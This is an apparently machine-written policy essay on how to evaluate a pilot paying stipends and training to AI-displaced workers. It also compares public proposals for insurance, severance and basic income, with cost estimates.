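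A comparison group is only useful if its members keep answering surveys. Suppose the pilot has 50 recipients and a comparison group of 50. At the end of the year, 30 recipients are working, as are 20 of the 40 comparison-group members who reply. The employment rate is ten points higher among recipients, but the actual difference could be anywhere from zero, if the ten people who didn't reply all found jobs, to 20 points, if none did. To keep people answering, the organisers could pay each member of the comparison group $50 a month, as OpenResearch did. For a group of 100, that would cost $60,000 a year, the same as five stipends. Paying them $25 for each of four surveys would cost $10,000, but more people would probably drop out.

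A waiting list would be easier to explain to applicants. The organisers could draw 50 names, start paying 25 people in January and promise the other 25 a stipend from July. At six months each, this would cost $300,000, and everyone would eventually be paid. But the comparison would end in July, just when researchers would want to see how the first group coped without the money. People waiting for a promised $6,000 might also put off taking a poor job, which would make the early group look more successful than it was. And with 25 people in each group, the organisers could reliably detect only a difference of 40 points or more. A waiting list is a good choice if they can't accept leaving anyone unpaid, but they would learn more from a permanent comparison group.

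Pooling several cohorts would allow the pilot to detect smaller differences. Five cohorts of 50, each with its own unpaid group of the same size, would give a total of 250 recipients and lower the detectable difference to about 13 points. This works only if the organisers keep the eligibility rules, payment and questions roughly the same across cohorts. If the first cohort were programmers paid for six months and the third were call centre workers paid for a year, the average result would not describe either group. The University of Chicago Inclusive Economy Lab found that studies of guaranteed income pilots are hard to combine because their questions, methods and outcomes differ. Others could use this pilot's results more easily if the organisers borrowed survey questions from an earlier trial.

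They should also publish their choice of main outcome before looking at any results. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the programme affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. An organiser who wants good news could then publicise only that one. The plan might name a single main outcome, such as holding a job of at least 20 hours a week one year after the first payment, and list everything else as secondary. To write it, the two partners would have to decide how to count a recipient who became a nurse's aide, or one who spent the year organising other workers.

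With recipients' consent, researchers might supplement the surveys with state payroll data. These records leave out freelance work, but they avoid a problem with survey answers, which can be distorted by poor memory or gratitude for the payments. The California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* describes a project on how long AI-exposed workers claim unemployment insurance and whether the benefits are adequate. Its findings might provide a real figure for similar people to use instead of the 50% guess in the sample-size example. They couldn't replace a lottery, because workers who apply to the AI Dividend may differ from other claimants in ways that state records don't show.

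An outside evaluator would make good results more believable. F4GI already has a connection to one, the Jain Family Institute, with which it jointly announced the Compton Pledge. The institute led the evaluation of one of the earliest and largest randomised trials of basic income in the US, according to its *Guaranteed Income*. The money might come from Anthropic's research fund, but Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reports that the fund will back work on public policies the company considers promising, so a private pilot would have to show that it was testing one. The pilot would also need a published plan and full control over its results, since critics would reasonably distrust an AI company's evaluation of help for people displaced by AI.

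### Did the cash or the training help?

Even a perfect comparison between AI Dividend recipients and people who didn't receive it would measure only the effect of the whole program. If recipients did better, the $1,000 might have given them time to search, a mentor might have introduced them to an employer, or the morning meeting might have given them a routine. A government that copied only the stipend might therefore not get the same results.

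Comparing recipients who do and don't attend the training wouldn't help much. People who turn up every day are probably more determined, healthier or less busy with children, and would find jobs sooner anyway. The former Oracle employees wouldn't be a fair comparison group either, because their experience, savings and severance differ too much from the recipients'.

The solution is to draw lots for four groups, as researchers did in the Rwandan trial. The employment rates here are invented.

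| | No training offered | Training offered |
|---|---|---|
| **No stipend** | 50% | 58% |
| **Stipend** | 48% | 60% |

The stipend alone lowers employment by two points and training alone raises it by eight, so the whole package would raise it by six if the two effects simply added up. Instead, the package raises employment by ten points compared with getting nothing. The extra four points come from combining the stipend with training, perhaps because people whose rent is paid can finish a project.

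With 100 people divided equally among the four groups, researchers could estimate the average effect of the stipend by comparing the 50 who got it with the 50 who didn't, and do the same for training. They could still detect only effects of about 28 points or more. Finding out whether cash and training work better together is much harder, because with 25 people in each group, the extra benefit from combining them would have to be at least about 56 points for researchers to detect it. To detect a five-point benefit, a government or a very large foundation would have to fund a study of roughly 12,600 people, half of them receiving stipends at a cost of about $75 million a year.

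The organisers could run a more modest test with their next 50 places by paying everyone from the first month and drawing lots to decide which 25 start the projects immediately and which 25 start in the fourth month. For three months, the only planned difference between the groups would be the training. The test would be too small and too short to learn much about jobs, but researchers could compare how many applications people send, how many interviews they get and whether an outside engineer thinks their code has improved. The late starters should get three months of mentoring after their stipend ends, so that they don't miss any of the training.

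## What a public programme would have to decide

Cort and Salazar describe the AI Dividend as a test of what a safety net for widespread AI disruption could look like. The pilot can show what 50 people do with $1,000 a month and a mentor. But a charity can choose recipients by judgement, turn people away without explanation and stop when the money runs out. A government that promised this help by law would need rules for eligibility, refusals and funding.

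### What the law would have to settle

Congress would need a definition of displacement that thousands of officials could apply consistently. The pilot's assessors could accept Dean Grey because they found his history convincing, but a statute would have to specify whether someone who was never hired counts, how far a freelancer's income must fall, and how large a part AI must have played. Trade law's "contributed importantly" wording would help only with the last. The statute would also have to define AI. A chatbot that replaces call centre staff would presumably count, but an ordinary phone menu might not, even if it replaced just as many people.

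Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests a rough test in Fradkin and Benzell's podcast interview *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers* (2026). A layoff would plausibly be due to AI if the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and the employer has recently invested in it. Officials could check both conditions quickly, though Marinescu accepts that they would sometimes wrongly include or exclude people. The test would also weaken over time, because once nearly every firm pays for AI software, the second condition will exclude hardly anyone and eligibility will depend almost entirely on occupation.

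A new legal entitlement would need a way for rejected applicants to appeal, similar to the fair hearing that federal law requires states to offer anyone denied unemployment insurance (UI). Hearings about whether AI caused a job loss would be hard to run because the employer holds most of the evidence, so hearing officers would need the power to demand staffing plans and software contracts. Employers would also want to appeal if a finding against them raised their taxes. Suppose 500,000 people apply, half are rejected and a tenth of those appeal. An officer who hears three cases a day gets through about 700 a year, so the 25,000 appeals would require about 36 officers.

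The government would also have to decide when help begins. A permanent programme protects the first people affected, while one with a trigger costs little if AI does little damage. The United States already uses triggers to extend UI in states with high unemployment. Under one version, which is optional for states, the extra weeks start when unemployment has averaged at least 6.5% for three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of a recent year. The national rate was 4.1% in November (Sperling 2026, *On AI*), so a national trigger at 6.5% would provide nothing now for young people shut out of AI-exposed occupations. A trigger based on young workers in particular occupations would respond sooner, but it would rely on smaller, noisier samples, and lobbyists would argue over which occupations to include.

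Permanent revenue is harder to arrange than a donation, partly because a public programme has to pay out most when wages and payroll taxes are falling. Legislators could let spending rise with the number of eligible people, or cap it and accept that some will miss out. Marinescu blames a funding cap set by Congress for the small reach of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme for workers who lost jobs to imports.

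Finally, the government would have to justify what it does for everyone else who is out of work. Suppose two women lose their jobs at the same call centre in the same month, one because a chatbot now answers her calls and the other because a client took its business elsewhere. They have the same rent and the same prospects. A charity with 50 places can reasonably say that it can't help everybody, but a government that paid only the first woman would need a better reason for excluding the second.

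### What the current proposals would do

Marinescu's proposal, *Resilient by Design*, has two parts because nobody knows how much work AI will eliminate. One part, AI Adjustment Insurance, is meant for a period when many people have to change jobs but other jobs exist. It would give AI-displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. For example, if the Oregon parent could find only a job paying $33,200, she would earn $10,000 a year less than before. Wage insurance covering half the gap would pay her $5,000 a year on top of her wages.

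In the interview, Marinescu cites research on the wage insurance in TAA, which lasted two years. The insurance got people back to work faster, in jobs that paid no less than those they would otherwise have taken, and the extra payroll taxes repaid the subsidy. The evidence for it is stronger than for most of the alternatives, though few people received the insurance. Seth Benzell, one of the interviewers, objects that in a much larger programme, many recipients might find no job or take one that somebody else would have got.

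The second part, the Digital Dividend, is for a world in which many jobs never come back. A small sales tax on digital companies would go into an investment fund, and the fund's returns would go to everyone in cash. Congress could start with a tax close to zero and raise it if jobs became scarce. The fund would take a long time to grow large enough to pay much. At a 4% return, it would need $6.75 trillion to pay each of roughly 270 million adults $1,000 a year. If mass unemployment came within a few years, most of the money would have to come directly from taxes.

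Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) also proposes insurance against AI-driven disruption and estimates its cost. Litan earlier co-wrote Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005), which proposed insurance for workers hurt by offshoring. It argued for wage insurance partly because a new employer trains the worker on the job, whereas a general course doesn't guarantee work at the end. It also cited a Canadian pilot in which wage insurance shortened unemployment by an average of 4.4%, or about five days in a 16-week search. A programme might need both the AI Dividend and wage insurance, since the first supports workers while they look for a job and the second supports them once they've found one.

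Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues for helping workers now, even though the pace and scale of job losses are uncertain. The organisation's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* says the present system falls short because of the level and length of benefits, and because some eligible people never apply, put off by confusing rules or complicated forms. New money wouldn't reach those people unless the government also made claiming easier.

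In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) makes the proposal closest to the thinking of Cort's group. Unions and worker centers could set up their own government-certified unemployment funds. Workers who lost their jobs could choose one of these or the state's fund, and their payroll contributions would go to the fund they chose. That fund would pay benefits, arrange retraining and help with the job search. What We Will calls itself a worker center, so it could in principle apply to run a fund.

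*Solidarity Insurance*, a summary of the idea from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, describes benefits that would replace 60% of wages for at least six months. They would cover independent contractors, people entering the labour market, strikers, and people who quit because AI had substantially worsened their working conditions. A tax on AI platforms would fund an extra layer of benefits for people displaced by AI. A Mississippi programmer earning $80,000 a year would get $4,000 a month, almost four times the state's present maximum. The Oregon parent would gain nothing from the 60% rule, because her state already replaces 65% of her pay.

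In polling for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published Hertel-Fernandez's article, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. Employers would probably fight it hard, since their payroll taxes would help pay people on strike against them.

Bores's plan covers the whole country. Bores, a Democratic candidate for the US House when Axios first reported the plan in April, calls it an insurance policy. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, squeezed wages in affected industries, or a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching job growth. If the economy crossed one of these thresholds, the plan would fund direct payments, education and help with changing jobs, and public oversight of AI. He doesn't give numbers for the thresholds or say how much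 each person would get.

The plan has three sources of money. One is a tax on tokens, the small units in which AI companies measure and bill for use of their models. Another is a change to tax rules that Bores thinks favour buying AI over hiring people. The third is warrants, which give the government the right to buy shares in AI companies at a fixed price. If a share trades at $200 and the warrant lets the government buy it for $500, the government makes $300 a share if the price rises to $800, but nothing if it never passes $500. Bores reasons that AI companies will be worth most when they have replaced the most labour. But their shares could crash while their customers were still cutting jobs, and the warrants would pay nothing when people most needed help.

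| | Who qualifies | Payment | Length | Funding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dividend | Selected AI-displaced workers | Up to $1,000 a month, plus training | 6 to 12 months | Donations | $300,000 at the start |
| Marinescu: AI Adjustment Insurance | Workers laid off because of AI | UI, retraining and part of any drop in pay | Longer than ordinary UI | Public money | Depends on how many people officials certify |
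| Marinescu: Digital Dividend | Everyone | Small at first | Permanent | Sales tax on digital companies | Rises if jobs become scarce |
| Hertel-Fernandez: Solidarity Insurance | Most jobless people, with extra for AI displacement | 60% of previous wages | At least six months | Payroll taxes, federal subsidies and a tax on AI platforms | Payroll cost rises from about 0.6% to 2% of wages |
| Bores's plan | Americans generally | No amount given | Begins at a trigger | Token tax, warrants and tax changes | No figure given |

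### Help by cause or help by need

Marinescu defended special treatment for AI-displaced workers by comparing AI with trade, arguing that the country has decided to let companies deploy AI quickly, that most people may eventually gain, and that the government should help those who lose out along the way. Benzell asked why a world without AI should be the baseline, since banning it would hurt people too. Marinescu replied that the baseline matters less than the decision not to control AI's effect on jobs. That is a good argument for helping displaced workers, but it also applies to people who lose their jobs when governments choose to raise interest rates or let supermarkets drive small shops out of business, and governments rarely compensate them.

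There is a more practical case for a separate programme. Someone whose occupation is shrinking may need a year or more to move into another, which is longer than ordinary unemployment insurance lasts. A programme for this group would cost far less than better benefits for all unemployed workers, so Congress might be more willing to pass it.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects that nobody knows whom to help. A decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have been a waste. The article recommends strengthening unemployment insurance instead, because it already exists in every state and works whatever caused the layoff. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) also favours better social insurance, but because it thinks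 blaming technology distracts people from employers' power over workers. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, adds that more productive technology makes ordinary welfare benefits easier to afford.

Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Business Insider that he was "1000% for scaling up unemployment insurance and anti-poverty policies". He wants governments to use "well-designed means testing" to direct their limited money. Unemployment insurance (UI) and means-tested aid would help different people. UI depends on work history and generally ignores savings, so an Oracle engineer with $200,000 in the bank can claim it. A means test would exclude that engineer but could admit a penniless graduate who has never had a job. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* points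 out that most recent graduates can't get UI because they haven't worked long enough. Raising UI benefits alone would therefore miss the young people for whom the evidence of harm from AI is strongest.

Defenders of a separate programme can reply that Congress has had decades to fix UI and hasn't, and that displaced workers can't wait for a general reform. But TAA was a separate programme, and Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that it didn't reach many of the people it was meant to help.

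On balance, need is a better basis for choosing recipients, while AI's role in job losses is a better guide to who should pay. Congress could tax AI companies and the businesses that use their products, then spend the money on everyone out of work. Tax officials can measure sales of AI services much more reliably than benefit officials can establish why a particular copywriter lost her clients. Solidarity Insurance comes close to this, although its extra layer for AI displacement would still require officials to establish whether AI caused a job loss.

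Solon and Gramm oppose both approaches, arguing in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The largest American cash trials found lower employment, which gives them some support. Marinescu answers that this matters less when there are too few jobs. If 100 people are competing for ten vacancies and some send fewer applications, employers still fill all ten.

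Edwards (2026) thinks health insurance is the main obstacle and that both sides are overlooking it. Many Americans get cover through their jobs, and someone who keeps it after a layoff usually has to pay the employer's share too. Family cover cost an average of about $27,000 in 2025, or $2,250 a month, more than twice the AI Dividend's stipend. Brookings also wants health benefits to move with the worker, which could be worth more than the cash to a laid-off parent with a chronically ill child.

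### Making employers pay

A severance law would make the companies that cut the jobs pay. If the law required two months' pay, the bank in the earlier example would owe its 40 former call centre workers about $286,000, compared with the $1.7 million a year it saves in wages. The workers would get the money when they left, without waiting for an agency's decision.

Employers already pay more unemployment insurance tax when they lay people off, but only up to a maximum rate. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that companies with many layoffs may not pay the full cost. A company already at the maximum could dismiss another 100 people without its rate rising. Removing the limit would be simpler than creating an AI programme.

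Kaminska (2026), writing about Britain, wants to go further and give workers replaced by AI a legal right to shares in the company. The shares would pay dividends for years, in proportion to the workers' old salaries, so they would benefit from the productivity gains that led to their layoffs. But this gives employers a strong reason to deny that AI was involved, and workers would have to go to court to prove otherwise. Shares in a failing company would also be worth very little. A law requiring severance for every large layoff would avoid disputes over whether AI was the cause.

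Companies can reply that if layoffs cost more, they will hire fewer permanent staff and more contractors. That would hurt new graduates, whose main problem is finding work. Severance also doesn't help freelancers or people who have never had a job. It would work best alongside public help, with employers paying for the first months after a layoff.

### Paying everyone

Supporters of universal basic income (UBI) think any eligibility test will miss people. BIEN's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) gives the examples of a designer who loses contracts without counting as unemployed, a junior lawyer no firm hires, and a teacher who has to produce twice as much for the same pay. Neither UI nor a severance law would help any of them, and a means-tested benefit probably wouldn't help the teacher. An essay on BIEN's website (2026) adds that the income should already be in place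 when people lose their jobs, so that they don't have to prove they are desperate first.

The usual objection is cost. Fradkin told Marinescu that even $1,000 a month would not be enough to let people stop working, and that the country couldn't afford it anyway. He asked what would happen if AI added half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After five years, an economy of about $30 trillion would be about $750 billion bigger than it would otherwise have been. Even if the government could tax away the whole gain, it would raise only about $230 a month for each adult. Marinescu replied that anyone who expects mass unemployment from AI should also expect much faster growth, so a payment that grows with the economy would become affordable if it became necessary. But the job losses could easily come several years before the growth.

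Sperling, a former economic adviser to President Clinton, objects instead that people want to work, that full employment gives them the power to demand higher wages, and that equal payments to everyone would use up the money needed to create jobs. He would rather pay people to do useful work, such as caregiving. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, also wants a mass employment programme, funded by a tax on AI. According to Fortune (2026), a Milken-Harris poll suggests that workers want help with the transition more than "a check to sit it out". UBI supporters can answer that the cash doesn't stop anyone from working, and that a public job doesn't help someone who is ill or caring for a parent.

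Some campaigners see no need to choose. The Economic Security Project recommends modernising UI as well as establishing an income floor.

### What it would cost

Paying 100,000 displaced workers $12,000 each for a year would cost $1.2 billion before administration. If training took a third of the total budget, as it did in TAA, the programme would cost $1.8 billion.

This assumes that officials can identify the right 100,000 people. The pilot can't overspend by misjudging applicants, because it has only about 50 places, but a legal entitlement has no such limit. In February 2026, 7.57 million people were unemployed. If 100,000 of them had lost work to AI and 5% of the others also passed the test, the government would pay another 373,500 people and the bill would rise to $5.7 billion.

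Dropping the requirement that AI caused the job loss would cost even more. About a quarter of unemployed people in early 2026, roughly 1.9 million, had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the official definition of long-term unemployment. The table also includes two scenarios from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), in which AI reduces the number of people in work by 2% or 6%.

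| Who gets $12,000 a year | People | Annual payments |
|---|---|---|
| The original group of displaced workers | 100,000 | $1.2 billion |
| All long-term unemployed people | 1.9 million | $22.8 billion |
| Displaced workers, if AI cuts employment by 2% | 3.2 million | $38.4 billion |
| All unemployed people | 7.57 million | $90.8 billion |
| Displaced workers, if AI cuts employment by 6% | 9.6 million | $115.2 billion |
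| Every adult | about 270 million | $3.2 trillion |

Including all long-term unemployed people makes the programme 19 times as expensive, but it still costs less than 1% as much as paying every adult. The unemployment rate has fallen slightly since February, so the current totals for unemployed people would be a little lower.

The $22.8 billion estimate also depends on payments stopping when somebody finds work. At any one time, 1.9 million people are long-term unemployed, but over a year some leave the group and others join it. If the whole group turned over every six months, 3.8 million people would qualify during the year. Promising each of them 12 payments, whether or not they found a job, would cost $45.6 billion.

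These sums are large for a tax on AI alone. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* attributes the idea of a 3% token tax to Anthropic and argues for 15% to 25% instead. At 3%, AI companies would need $40 billion of taxable sales to cover the original 100,000 workers and $760 billion to cover all long-term unemployed people. At 15%, they would need $152 billion of taxable sales to cover the larger group, if customers didn't cut back or buy from untaxed suppliers abroad.
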